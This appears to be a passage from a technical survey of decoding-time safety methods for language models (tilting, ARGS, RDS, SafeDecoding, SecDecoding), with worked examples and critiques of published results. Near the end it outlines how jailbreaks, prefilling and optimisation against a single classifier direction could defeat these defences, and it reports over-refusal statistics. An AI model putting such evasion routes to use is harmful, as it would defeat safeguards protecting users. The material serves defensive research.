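With $\lambda = 5$, the example's probabilities become 0.08 for "to", 0.05 for "by", 0.55 for "not" and 0.32 for "illegal". This distribution scores 3.05 on the objective, compared with 2.45 for always writing "not", 1.90 for always writing "illegal" and 1.70 for the unchanged base model.

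Einbinder and colleagues describe an equivalent form in which the operator sets a minimum average safety value and the decoder adjusts $\lambda$ at every step to meet it. In the example, a minimum of 0.8 would require a $\lambda$ of about 4.1. If the base model already meets the minimum, $\lambda$ is zero and its token probabilities don't change.

Bayes' rule is the same tilt with $\log V$ in place of $V$ and $\lambda = 1$. In the example, it gives almost the same probabilities as a tilt with $\lambda = 2$, which gives 0.38, 0.19, 0.28 and 0.15. The two rules differ more when every candidate is dangerous. Between two tokens with safety values of 0.01 and 0.04, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of the safer one by 4, whereas a tilt with $\lambda = 5$ multiplies them by only 1.16, because the tilt depends on the absolute difference in safety, which is only 0.03.

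The tilt is the best choice only for a single step, because $V$ leaves out any later steering. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing one step is a narrower problem than finding the best distribution over whole replies. The derivation also treats $V$ as known, although in practice it is estimated. Einbinder and colleagues prove that if no estimate is off by more than $\eta$, the errors can shift at most $\tanh(\lambda\eta/2)$ of the probability from some tokens to others. With errors of up to 0.1, that limit is 10% at $\lambda = 2$, 24% at $\lambda = 5$ and 46% at $\lambda = 10$. Their method replaces the exponential with a hard threshold partly for this reason.

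Mudgal and colleagues' experiments suggest that the quality of the scorer matters a lot. They steered PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, towards longer replies and then towards helpful and harmless ones. Tilting each token increased reply length more for a given KL divergence than several methods that retrain the model. The same rule gave little improvement in helpfulness and harmlessness, as judged by a larger model. On finished replies, the helpfulness scorers gave the higher score to the reply people preferred in only 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model that supplied their training targets. Candidates that differ by one token are probably even harder to tell apart.

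### Adding a score and taking the maximum

ARGS, short for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search, adds a weighted reward to the base model's output and keeps the candidate with the highest total. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, define the total for token $v$ as

$$s(v) = \mathrm{LM}(v \mid \text{prefix}) + w \cdot r(\text{prefix}, v)$$

where $r$ is a reward model's score for the extended prefix and $w$ is its weight. They describe the LM term only as "the model's assigned output", which could mean a probability or a logit. Einbinder and colleagues write it as a probability, while *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), which uses ARGS as a baseline, adds the reward to the raw logits.

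The two readings can lead to different token choices. With probabilities, and $V$ as the reward, "to" scores 0.70 at $w = 0.5$ and "not" scores 0.575. At $w = 1$, "not" has the highest score at 1.05, followed by "illegal" at 1.03 and "to" at 0.80. With logits, "to" still has the highest score at $w = 1$, and "not" doesn't overtake it until $w$ reaches about 2.4.

The ARGS experiments probably used logits for LM, judging by the results of a second version of the method. This version samples from a softmax over the totals, at a temperature of 0.7, instead of taking the maximum. If LM were a probability, then without any reward the most likely candidate could be at most about four times as likely as the least likely one. "Illegal" would come up 18% of the time in the example, compared with 2% under ordinary sampling at that temperature. Text written this way would probably be close to nonsense,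 yet the sampled version scored almost the same as the greedy one (0.525 against 0.526) for coherence, a measure of how close in meaning the reply is to the prompt. If the experiments did use logits, ARGS isn't a separate rule, because its totals are the logits of an exponential tilt with $\lambda = w$ and the greedy version picks the most likely token under that tilt.

The probability reading is worse in principle, because it nearly erases the base model's preferences among unlikely tokens. Suppose the list also contained "purple", with a probability of 0.001 subtracted from that of "to", and a safety value of 0.99 because a nonsensical continuation rarely helps someone steal. "Purple" would win once $w$ passed 4.9 with probabilities, but only once it passed 390 with logits.

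In the main test, Khanov and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the preferred replies in HH-RLHF and trained a reward model on the same dataset's preference pairs. With ten candidates and $w = 1.5$, greedy ARGS raised the average reward from 5.73, the score for ordinary greedy decoding, to 6.87. The same reward model was used to guide decoding and to score the replies, so the average would probably have risen even if the replies had not improved. GPT-4's judgements on 300 prompts are better evidence. ARGS won or tied on 64% of prompts against greedy decoding, 54% against top-k sampling and 55% against top-p sampling. Because these figures include ties, they don't show that ARGS is better than ordinary sampling.

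In one example, ARGS gave a more useful but more repetitive reply than the greedy baseline. When asked about winter gloves, the baseline replied that it wasn't sure it understood, while ARGS recommended leather gloves and then wrote seven sentences in a row that began "They are also".

Khanov and colleagues also compared ARGS with two training methods, using the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model and a different set of human preferences. ARGS reached an average reward of 5.98, compared with 5.88 for reinforcement learning with PPO and 5.65 for DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs. The main attraction of ARGS was that it matched PPO without retraining the base model, although it was again evaluated on the same reward it had optimised.

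### Sorting by score alone

The simplest rule ranks the short list by safety value and takes the top candidate, which is "illegal" in the example. The base model's probability affects only which tokens make the list, so a token that the model would write 5% of the time can be chosen over one that it would write 60% of the time.

Sorting only requires the scorer to rank tokens correctly, but it ignores how much their scores differ. Suppose a user asks for a soup recipe and the four most likely tokens, with the same probabilities as before, have safety values of 0.990, 0.991, 0.992 and 0.993. Bayes' rule and the tilt would leave the probabilities almost unchanged, and the additive rule with $w = 1$ would keep the most likely token. Sorting would still choose the fourth, for a gain of 0.003 in safety, which is smaller than any realistic scorer's error. Sorting can therefore do the most needless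 damage on harmless requests, unless a separate mechanism determines when to use it.

Mudgal and colleagues use a less strict form of sorting. They sample $K$ blocks of $M$ tokens from the base model, keep the block with the highest score and repeat. The base model's probabilities still affect the choice, because unlikely blocks seldom appear among the samples. In the car example, sampling four single tokens and keeping the safest would select "illegal" 19% of the time instead of always.

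Choosing between blocks improved helpfulness and harmlessness substantially, whereas tilting single tokens had improved them only a little. Longer blocks did better, up to 32 tokens, the longest that Mudgal and colleagues tried. This is probably because 32 tokens can change how a reply turns out far more than one token can, so even a rough scorer can tell which block is better.

### The same four words under every rule

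The table gives the chance of each word under each rule, with the additive rule interpreted in terms of probabilities. The last two columns give the average safety value after the choice and the KL divergence from the base model.

| Rule | "to" | "by" | "not" | "illegal" | Average value | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sampling | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Bayes' rule | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
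| Tilt, λ = 2 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Tilt, λ = 5 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 1.29 |
| Additive, w = 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Additive, w = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 2.30 |
| Sorting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.98 | 3.00 |

At $w = 0.5$ the additive rule is less safe at this step than standard sampling, even though it uses exact safety values. Standard sampling writes one of the two safe words 15% of the time. The additive rule always takes the token with the highest score, so it never writes a safe word until $w$ reaches 0.67, where the safety value jumps from 0.20 to 0.95. A tilt moves smoothly through the values in between, but it leaves some risk, since even with $\lambda = 5$ it writes "to" or "by" 13% of the time.

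Taking the maximum also reduces variety, because the same prompt always gets the same reply. In Khanov and colleagues' tests, the sampled version of ARGS had a higher diversity score than the greedy version (0.77 against 0.67) but a lower reward (6.56 against 6.87). With Rashid and colleagues' prefix-trained scorer, however, sampling led to higher reward.

Guiding too strongly can make the text worse. Khanov and colleagues found that the average reward rose with $w$ up to a point and then fell, and that large weights made replies less coherent. They suspect that a heavy weight favours tokens that score well immediately at the expense of the reply as a whole. In FUDGE's topic task, the strength setting was the number of topic words the text should eventually contain. Raising it from 2 to 4 to 8 increased topic success from 0.49 to 0.59 to 0.76, but also raised perplexity from 38.6 to 40.7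 to 56.5.

A strength that works with one scorer may be wrong for another. Adding a constant to every score doesn't affect the tilt, the additive rule or sorting, but stretching or shrinking the differences between candidates affects the first two. If a scorer gave every token half its true value, a tilt with $\lambda = 5$ would act like one with $\lambda = 2.5$, and the chance of "not" would fall from 0.55 to 0.34. Halving the values would not affect Bayes' rule, which depends on their ratios, but a constant offset would. If every value were 0.1 too low, the chance of "to" under Bayes' rule would fall from 0.35 to 0.25. Reward models have no fixed scale, so the $w = 1.5$ that suited Khanov and colleagues' reward model is little help in choosing a weight for a safety value between 0 and 1.

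### What the length of the list decides

If the decoder in the example kept only two candidates, Bayes' rule would reach a safety value of 0.24 and sorting would reach 0.30, the highest any rule could achieve. Standard sampling from all four words achieves 0.34, so no rule could make up for the safety lost by shortening the list.

The number of candidates needed probably depends on how low the model ranks the useful tokens. In FUDGE's topic task, scoring 100, 200 and 400 candidates gave success scores of 0.54, 0.59 and 0.61, so most of the improvement came by 200. Khanov and colleagues found only slight differences between 10 and 40 candidates. When a request is plainly harmful, a chat model with safety training is likely to rank the start of a refusal among its top few tokens. A model without such training, or one that a jailbreak has already led to begin complying, may rank every safe continuation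 much lower.

Lengthening the list also adds tokens that fit the text badly. Rules that keep the base model's probability usually avoid choosing them. If "purple" were added to the list, Bayes' rule would choose it 0.3% of the time and a tilt with $\lambda = 5$ would choose it 0.7% of the time. Sorting doesn't keep that probability and has no $\lambda$ or $w$, so its strength can be adjusted only by changing the length of the list. It chooses "to" with one candidate, "by" with two, "not" with three, "illegal" with four and "purple" with five.

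## Root Defence Strategies: reordering the top candidates with a small classifier

Root Defence Strategies, or RDS, ranks the short list of candidate tokens by a classifier's score and outputs the first, regardless of the probability the base model gave it. *Root Defense Strategies* first appeared in 2024. The version published at the ACL conference (Zeng, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes a linear classifier fitted to 200 questions and a small draft network that reduces the computation needed for scoring. It reports far fewer harmful replies, no rise in false refusals, and faster generation than the undefended model. The speed claim needs the most qualification, and it isn't obvious what the score measures.

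### A classifier fitted to 200 questions

To train the classifier, Zeng and colleagues took 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions from the data behind DRO, an earlier defence that tunes the embedding of a safety prompt. They ran each question through the base model and kept the top layer's hidden state $h$. The training set contained no reply tokens. The classifier has three steps.

1. Centre. Subtract $u$, the mean of the 200 hidden states.
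2. Project. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the 200 states vary most. With $m$ of these directions as the columns of a matrix $V_{\text{pc}}$, compute $V_{\text{pc}}^{T}(h-u)$, which leaves $m$ numbers.
3. Score. Multiply those numbers by learned weights $W$ and add a learned offset $b$.

$$c = W\,V_{\text{pc}}^{T}(h-u) + b$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy between the score and the label, which is 1 for harmful questions and 0 for harmless ones. The printed loss takes the logarithm of the raw score, but that score can be negative, so it presumably passes through a sigmoid first, which wouldn't change the order of the candidates.

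The projection matters because the training set is small. In a model like Vicuna-7B, $h$ has 4,096 numbers, and a linear classifier that used all of them could fit almost any labels, even random ones, on 200 examples. Zeng and colleagues plot the first four components. If the classifier uses the same four, it has to learn only four weights and an offset.

All three steps are linear, so they collapse into one. Write $a = V_{\text{pc}}W^{T}$. The difference between two candidates' scores is then

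$$c_1 - c_2 = a \cdot (h_1 - h_2)$$

The mean and the offset cancel when candidates are compared, so RDS ranks them by how far each one moves the hidden state along a single fixed direction learned from questions.

The direction separates new harmful questions from harmless ones very well, but less well when the harmless ones look dangerous. Zeng and colleagues measured this by AUC, the chance that a random harmful question scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.99 or 1.00 on a mix of AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and a held-out set of harmless questions. On XSTest, which includes safe prompts that look dangerous, it ranged from 0.65 for Llama 2 to 0.89 for Qwen2. The researchers suspect that the classifier reacts to alarming words in harmless sentences.

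### One step of the decoder

At each step, the decoder takes the base model's $k$ most likely tokens. To score a candidate, the classifier needs the hidden state the model would have after writing it. Running the full model on every candidate is slow, so RDS uses a draft head from EAGLE, a speculative-decoding method, to predict that state from the current hidden state and the candidate's embedding. The head has one fully connected layer and one decoder layer, compared with 32 decoder layers in Vicuna-7B.

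As a toy example, suppose each hidden state has two numbers. The mean is (1, 0), the single direction is (0.8, 0.6), the weight is 2 and the offset is −0.5. The head predicts (1, 0.5) for the candidate "by" and (2, 1) for "not".

- "by": centring gives (0, 0.5), the projection is 0.3, and the score is 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1.
- "not": centring gives (1, 1), the projection is 1.4, and the score is 2 × 1.4 − 0.5 = 2.3.

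The published rule selects the candidate with the highest score, which is "not", even if the base model assigned "by" six times the probability. The predicted state for "not" then becomes the starting point for the next step.

Zeng and colleagues describe this as adjusting the candidates' logits, but their formulas for the choice use only the score. They also don't report $k$, the only setting that controls the strength of such a rule, so anyone reproducing the system would have to guess it.

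### Which way the score points

In the toy case, the candidate with the *highest* "harmful score" won, which looks like a mistake. Zeng and colleagues write in their introduction that RDS favours tokens with lower harmfulness, and in the first version of the paper the system minimised the score. But the published formula takes the maximum, which, with harmful questions labelled 1, selects the candidate whose hidden state looks most like that of a harmful question.

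A pilot study by Zeng and colleagues suggests why this might work anyway. Before building RDS, they ran the classifier over replies from five chat models, one reply per question, and plotted the scores of the first eight tokens and the last. After harmless questions, nearly all the early tokens fell on the harmless side of the boundary. After harmful questions, compliant replies fell on the harmless side and some refusals fell on the harmful side, so a filter based on this boundary would flag those refusals and let dangerous answers through. But refusals tended to score higher than compliant replies, so a decoder that picks the highest-scoring token will tend to refuse.

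The evidence for that ordering is weaker than the paper suggests. On the 100 harmful training questions, Vicuna-7B complied with 5% and Llama 3 with 9%, which makes about 14 compliant replies at one reply per question. The other three models complied with none, so they had no compliant replies to compare with their refusals. Zeng and colleagues also infer the ordering from plots and do not report how often a refusal outscored a compliant reply.

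The score may measure whether the model is about to refuse rather than whether the request is harmful, though this is an inference, not a claim from the paper. The models refused nearly every harmful training question and answered nearly every harmless one, so the two labels were almost the same and a linear classifier could have learned either. If it learned to detect refusal, the pilot result makes sense. After "I'm sorry", the model is still in a refusing state and the score stays high. After a compliant opening, the model has left that state, and the score falls although the request is as harmful as before. A high score would then indicate a reply that will probably end safely, which is closer to the safety value $V$ than to $1 - V$.

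The main results fit this reading. Compliance with harmful requests fell sharply, whereas a decoder that minimised the score would have favoured compliant tokens, given the pilot's ordering. When Zeng and colleagues removed the draft head and computed exact hidden states, RDS refused slightly more of XSTest's safe prompts than the undefended model did on three of the five models (22% against 20%, 15% against 12%, and 67% against 64%). A score that favours refusing would have this effect, but on Vicuna-7B refusals fell from 4% to zero.

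Refusals might instead score high because they mention the crime, but this explanation is less convincing for the opening tokens, since "I'm sorry" doesn't mention one.

The paper links to a code repository, where the line that sorts the candidates would show whether RDS picks those with the highest or lowest scores. Anyone applying the method to another model should still check the sign of the score there, for example by scoring a few known refusals and known compliant replies. A model without safety training may have no refusing state for the classifier to detect.

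### Safety and refusals on five models

Zeng and colleagues compared RDS with five other defences. Three change the prompt: the Llama 2 safety prompt, Self-Reminder, which wraps the question in an instruction to answer responsibly, and DRO. The other two are Self-Examination and SafeDecoding, which raises the probability of refusal wording learned from a second, safety-tuned model. Each cell below gives two percentages, calculated from the paper's figures for the separate sets: the average compliance rate on three harmful sets, then the average false refusal rate on two harmless sets.

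| Defence | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | Qwen2 | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 / 2.0 | 28.0 / 10.0 | 6.0 / 6.0 | 9.0 / 32.5 | 2.0 / 6.0 |
| Safety prompt | 19.7 / 8.0 | 12.0 / 15.0 | 1.0 / 4.0 | 0 / 45.5 | 0 / 18.0 |
| Self-Reminder | 13.7 / 27.5 | 3.7 / 25.0 | 0 / 12.5 | 0 / 48.5 | 0.3 / 50.0 |
| DRO | 12.7 / 16.0 | 2.7 / 36.0 | 0.7 / 12.0 | 4.3 / 45.5 | 0.3 / 18.0 |
| Self-Examination | 7.7 / 13.0 | 1.7 / 14.5 | 0 / 12.0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 29.0 |
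| SafeDecoding | 7.0 / 34.0 | 2.0 / 38.0 | 0 / 31.5 | 0 / 56.0 | 0 / 33.0 |
| RDS | 5.3 / 0 | 1.3 / 6.0 | 0 / 6.0 | 0 / 32.5 | 0 / 6.0 |
| RDS, no draft head | 4.0 / 0 | 0.7 / 11.0 | 0 / 7.5 | 0 / 34.0 | 0 / 6.0 |

RDS is only slightly ahead of its best rivals on compliance, but further ahead on false refusals. SafeDecoding cut Vicuna-7B's compliance to 7.0% but made it refuse a third of the harmless questions, while RDS cut compliance to 5.3% and the phrase search found no false refusals. RDS did not change the false refusal rate on Qwen2, Llama 2 or Llama 3. Most of the room for improvement was with the Vicuna models on HEx-PHI, where RDS cut compliance from 89% to 16% for Vicuna-7B and from 46% to 4% for Vicuna-13B.

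Zeng and colleagues attribute the low refusal rate to RDS judging only the reply, not the question. That can't be quite right, because every hidden state in the reply also carries information from the question, and the classifier was trained only on questions. A simpler explanation is that refusal wording is rarely among the top candidates after a harmless question, so RDS usually has no refusal to promote.

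The paper gives SafeDecoding's average false refusal rate on Vicuna-7B as 24.0% in both the table and the text, but the rates on the two sets it covers are 4% and 64%, which average 34.0%. This error makes RDS's lead over SafeDecoding look smaller than it is.

Vicuna-13B's undefended compliance is 22% on AdvBench and 16% on MaliciousInstruct, the same as Vicuna-7B's, although the two models are far apart on HEx-PHI. The first version of the paper gave different undefended figures for Vicuna-13B on these two sets. The two models also have identical figures on both sets under every defence. Several of these are zeros, which could easily coincide, but the safety prompt gives 6% and 16% for both models, and DRO gives 2% and 3% for both. Someone may have copied the values from one model to the other. Until that is cleared up, the HEx-PHI figures are the ones to use for Vicuna-13B, and its 28.0%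 average is doubtful.

The XSTest results probably come from a small sample of the benchmark's 250 safe prompts. All 35 refusal rates for the undefended models, the rival defences and full RDS are multiples of 4%, as they would be with 25 prompts. If the sample was 25, the fall from 4% to 0% on Vicuna-7B was a difference of one prompt, and the fall from 20% to 12% on Vicuna-13B was a difference of two. The gap between SafeDecoding's 64% and RDS's 0% on Vicuna-7B is too large for the sample size to matter.

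The way the tests count replies may also bias the results. Zeng and colleagues report the percentage of questions on which a model complied or refused "in 5 samplings", but don't specify how many of the five replies must do so. RDS always takes the top-scoring token, so if it follows its formulas, its five replies to a question are identical. The undefended model samples at random, so its replies can differ. If one compliant reply in five is enough, a request that the model answers 10% of the time is counted as compliance 41% of the time. The same applies to false refusals, which could explain their fall on Vicuna-13B even if the classifier had no effect. Plain greedy decoding, which also gives one fixed reply, would have been a useful baseline.

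### Quality

Zeng and colleagues measured quality by having GPT-4 grade replies to the harmless questions in the Just-Eval benchmark on five aspects, each from 1 to 5. They report these grades for two of the five models.

| Defence | Vicuna-13B | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.49 | 4.63 |
| DRO | 3.99 | 3.86 |
| Self-Examination | 4.50 | 2.06 |
| SafeDecoding | 4.33 | 4.59 |
| RDS | 4.38 | 4.42 |

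Root Defence Strategies concludes that utility is largely unaffected. The losses are small, but RDS scored below the undefended version of both models on all five Just-Eval aspects, and on Llama 2 both helpfulness and depth fell by 0.35. SafeDecoding did better there, even though it refused 96% of XSTest's safe prompts on that model. Evidently, few Just-Eval questions trigger SafeDecoding's refusals.

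Zeng and colleagues attribute the other defences' losses to over-refusal, but that doesn't explain the loss under RDS, whose false refusal rate on Llama 2 didn't change. Worse wording is a more likely cause, since RDS discards the base model's ranking of the candidates at every token, even where safety isn't at stake.

The small loss is therefore surprising. Taking an arbitrary token from ten candidates at every step would soon produce nonsense. Either $k$ was very small, the score happens to agree with the base model most of the time, or the implementation gives the probabilities some weight that the formulas leave out. The published results aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

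### The speed claim

According to the ACL abstract, RDS improves safety "without compromising reasoning speed". The paper reports that RDS runs at 2.12 to 3.09 times the speed of the baselines, and its table lists speeds in tokens per second.

| Model | No defence | RDS | RDS, no draft head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 41.68 | 73.17 | 21.25 |
| Vicuna-13B | 31.74 | 78.29 | 16.85 |
| Llama 2 | 42.30 | 97.77 | 21.04 |
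| Llama 3 | 38.77 | 69.98 | 22.25 |
| Qwen2 | 34.61 | 73.46 | 20.39 |

The two ends of the claimed range, 2.12 and 3.09, seem to come from different comparisons. The first matches the ratio against undefended Qwen2, and the second matches the ratio against SafeDecoding on Vicuna-13B. The ratio ranges from 1.67 to 3.89 across every defence and model that Zeng and colleagues timed, and from 1.76 to 2.47 against the undefended models alone.

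The speedup comes entirely from the draft head. Without it, scoring the candidates slowed RDS to 50% to 59% of the undefended model's speed. With it, RDS was faster than the undefended model, but that baseline had no draft head, which can speed up plain decoding too. If the head sped up plain decoding on Vicuna-7B by the same factor of 3.4 as it did RDS, the undefended model would write more than 140 tokens a second, about twice as many as RDS. The factor may not be exactly the same for plain decoding, but a fair comparison would use a draft head in both cases, and the paper doesn't include that comparison.

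The timings are also noisy. Self-Reminder adds only two sentences to the prompt, yet Vicuna-7B ran 24% slower with it and Qwen2 ran 18% faster.

More importantly, it is unclear what the full model does while RDS is running. In ordinary speculative decoding, the large model checks every drafted token. Zeng and colleagues mention this draft-and-verify scheme when they review earlier work, but they describe no check in their own method. In their summary formula, the whole reply is the output of a draft model that starts from the question's hidden state and then, at each step, from the hidden state of the token just chosen.

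Read literally, this means that the full model processes the question and then stops, and the one-layer head supplies every later hidden state. Each prediction would build on the previous one, so errors would accumulate, and a Just-Eval average of 4.38 would be hard to explain. The full model therefore probably checks the drafted tokens in some way. It can't use the standard check, which restores the base model's own distribution and would undo the reordering. It would have to test drafted tokens against the reordered choice, or accept them more loosely. Which method the system uses affects both the speed and safety figures, because it determines which network generated the replies.

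The runs without the draft head avoid this problem because the full model computes every hidden state. On all five models, compliance was equal to or slightly lower than with the head, so the safety gain doesn't depend on it. The clearest evidence for the classifier comes from the version of RDS without the head, which generates about 20 tokens a second.

### Two questions about stealing a car

Zeng and colleagues print each defence's reply to "What's the best way of stealing a car?" DRO, SafeDecoding and Self-Reminder produced stock refusals. With the safety prompt, the model suggested using your own car, which counts as compliance but gives no help with theft. With RDS, the model began "The best way of stealing a car is not advisable", called theft illegal and dangerous, and recommended renting a car or taking public transport.

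The first eight words of the sentence read like the start of an answer, and then it changes course. Either the classifier ranked "The" above "I" and "As", the usual first words of a refusal, or those words weren't on the short list and RDS could not change course until a safe word was available. The reply also advises the user to look for "alternative ways to access a car without permission", meaning a loan or a rental. A decoder that ignores the base model's probabilities is prone to slips like this one.

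The replies to a second question, about stealing a car in the video game *Grand Theft Auto 4*, support the method better. With every defence except RDS, the model refused. With the safety prompt, it called theft in the game illegal and unethical, although it had given an answer about real theft with the same prompt. With RDS, the model noted that stealing a car is illegal and "not endorsed by Rockstar Games", the game's publisher, and then explained how to do it by ramming.

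The phrase search used to count refusals would probably miss "is not advisable", so it would count a harmless question that got this kind of reply as answered. The Just-Eval scores limit how often this could have happened on ordinary questions, but they don't cover the borderline questions in XSTest.

### What plain requests leave untested

The main limitation Zeng and colleagues identify is that RDS can only choose among the top $k$ tokens, so it may have no safe option if none of them begins or continues a refusal. RDS also refuses harmless questions when a model is so cautious that every candidate belongs to a refusal, which is why Llama 2 still refused 64% of XSTest's safe prompts.

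The experiments rarely test the first limit, because all three harmful sets contain plainly worded requests, for which a refusal is most likely to be among the top candidates. The paper gives jailbreaks as the reason for building RDS and discusses GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to a request, but its experiments include no jailbreaks.

A jailbreak could defeat RDS in two ways. Disguising the request, for example as fiction, may keep the hidden state away from the direction that the classifier learned, so the scores carry little information. The AUC of 0.65 to 0.89 on XSTest shows how quickly the classifier weakens when a prompt's wording doesn't match its intent. Making the model start by agreeing may leave the scores intact but push every refusal off the short list of candidates. Low compliance with direct requests is not evidence of how RDS would handle either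 jailbreak, or an attacker who knows about the classifier and optimises against it. Such an attack is feasible because the whole classifier amounts to one direction in the hidden state.

Three of the same researchers later worked on *SafeSteer* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a decoding-level defence for multimodal models, which take in more than text. They argue that the mix of input types makes jailbreaks especially hard to defend against.

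## Logit shifts computed from a second language model

Root Defence Strategies scores a short list of candidates with a small classifier. A second language model can score the whole vocabulary, because its output already contains a logit for every token. If two models are given the same prefix and one is safer than the other, the difference between their outputs gives a score for every token. For example, if the safer model gives "not" a higher probability and "by" a lower one, the difference favors "not" over "by". FUDGE needed a separate classifier output for each of its 200 candidates, whereas a pair of language models needs two runs per step however many tokens the decoder compares. However, each run takes far more compute than a small probe, and the models normally have to share the base model's vocabulary.

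### What the disagreement measures

Let $p^+$ be a model of replies that end safely and $p^-$ a model of replies that don't. Bayes' rule then says how a token $v$ changes the odds of a safe ending:

$$\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid \text{prefix}, v)}{P(\text{unsafe}\mid \text{prefix}, v)} = \frac{P(\text{safe}\mid \text{prefix})}{P(\text{unsafe}\mid \text{prefix})}\times\frac{p^+(v\mid\text{prefix})}{p^-(v\mid\text{prefix})}$$

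If the odds of a safe ending so far are 1 to 2, and the two models give "not" probabilities of 0.40 and 0.05, the last fraction is 0.40/0.05 = 8. The odds become 4 to 1, which raises the chance of a safe ending from 0.33 to 0.80. The ratio is therefore a forecast of whether the finished reply will be safe, although neither model outputs a harm score.

This only works if the two models differ in safety and nothing else, because any other difference also enters the ratio. If the safer model is worse at arithmetic, the ratio lowers the probability of correct digits. If the safer model starts refusals with "Sorry" where the base model starts them with "I", the ratio lowers the probability of "I".

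### GeDi, DExperts and SafeDecoding

GeDi (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) trains one small language model to write in two modes, toxic and non-toxic, selected by a code at the start of the text. Running it in both modes gives the probability of the text so far under each. With equal prior odds,

$$P(\text{safe}\mid y_{1:t}) = \frac{p^+(y_{1:t})}{p^+(y_{1:t}) + p^-(y_{1:t})}$$

GeDi also adjusts these probabilities for the length of the text. The decoder adds $\omega \log P(\text{safe})$ to each token's logit, where $\omega$ sets the strength of the shift. Krause and colleagues reported that GeDi generated text more than 30 times faster than PPLM, which needs gradient steps at every token.

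DExperts (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) uses two fine-tuned models, an expert trained on non-toxic text and an anti-expert trained on toxic text, and adds the difference between their logits directly:

$$\tilde z = z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)$$

With 25 GPT-2 continuations per ordinary prompt, DExperts cut the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 52% to 13%. Apart from the length adjustment, the DExperts and GeDi formulas nearly agree when the text already looks toxic. When it looks safe, GeDi's $\log P(\text{safe})$ is close to zero for most tokens, so its shift becomes small, while DExperts still shifts the logits.

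SafeDecoding, by Xu, Jiang and colleagues, brought the idea to chat models and jailbreaks. As *SafeDecoding* (2024) describes, the expert is a copy of the base model fine-tuned to refuse 36 harmful requests from 18 categories. The decoder finds tokens near the top of both models' lists, lengthening the lists until they share a set number of tokens. It then scores each shared token by

$$F(v) = P(v) + \alpha\,\big(P'(v) - P(v)\big)$$

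where $P$ is the base model's probability and $P'$ the expert's. It does this only for the first few tokens, after which the base model continues alone. Chat models usually settle whether to refuse in their opening words, so a short intervention can be enough.

SafeDecoding fails when the attacker controls the opening words of the reply. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) tested it against prefilling, an attack that supplies the start of a compliant reply. After ten prefilled tokens, Llama 2 7B complied with 33.0% of harmful requests without a defense and 33.9% with SafeDecoding.

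Zeng and colleagues also found that SafeDecoding has a high false refusal rate, but the measured rate depends heavily on how refusals are counted. In Wang, Zhu and Cheng's tests on XSTest, it was 65.6% when counted by searching for stock refusal phrases and 28.4% when counted by a judge model. The undefended model's rates were 26.8% and 20.0%. If the judge model was right, more than half of the responses flagged by the phrase search still answered the question.

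### A small pair steering a large model

SafeDecoding needs an expert as large as the base model. SecDecoding, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SecDecoding*, introduced, uses a pair of models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, one ordinary and one fine-tuned for safety, to steer a base model of up to 72 billion:

$$\tilde z_t = z_t + \alpha_t\,(z^{e}_t - z^{b}_t), \qquad \alpha_t = 10\,\big(1-e^{-10 d_t}\big)\,e^{-0.05(t-1)}$$

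Here $z^e$ and $z^b$ are the logits of the small expert and the small ordinary model, and $t$ is the position in the reply. To compute $d_t$, the decoder selects the tokens from a fixed refusal list that have a high enough probability under either small model, then adds up the differences between the two models' probabilities for those tokens. At the first token, a large difference such as $d_t = 0.5$ gives a strength of 9.9, while $d_t = 0.01$ gives about 1. When $d_t$ is zero, the base model's logits are not shifted. By the 61st token, the last factor alone has cut the strength to 5% of its starting level.

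The subtraction compensates for the gap in skill. Both small models are poor at mathematics, but they make mostly the same mistakes, and the subtraction cancels whatever they share. This leaves the effect of the fine-tuning, including side effects, which a small $d_t$ reduces when the request seems harmless.

A strength near 10 is very large. If fine-tuning doubles one token's probability relative to another, a strength of 10 multiplies their odds by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. At the start of a reply to a harmful request, the two small models almost entirely determine the first word.

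Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 50 AdvBench requests under seven kinds of jailbreak. The table gives average compliance rates. All the base models except Qwen2-7B were versions without safety training.

| Base model | No defence | SafeDecoding | SecDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 68% | 13% | 1% |
| Qwen2-72B | 88% | 79% | 8% |
| Llama3-8B | 63% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama3-70B | 90% | 71% | 12% |

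These rates come from a phrase search that counts any reply without a refusal phrase as compliance. This measure favours SecDecoding, which works by promoting refusal words. A reply that refuses and then answers anyway would also count as safe.

SecDecoding's effect on quality varied by model. On Qwen2-7B, it lowered the Just-Eval average only from 4.34 to 4.32, while SafeDecoding lowered it to 3.92. On Llama3-8B, SecDecoding's five Just-Eval scores average 4.20, compared with 4.36 undefended. The average printed in the paper, 3.80, doesn't match those scores. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell from 51.9% to 43.2% on Llama3-8B, so some side effects of the fine-tuning still affect the output.

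Wang, Liu and colleagues note that the shift can backfire when the small models and the base model tend to phrase refusals differently, because it can lower the probability of both phrasings and raise that of an unsafe token. An invented example with a strength of 1 shows how this can happen.

| Token | Base model | Small ordinary model | Small expert | Base model after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
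| "I" (can't help) | 0.500 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| "Sure" | 0.499 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| "Sorry" | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.04 |

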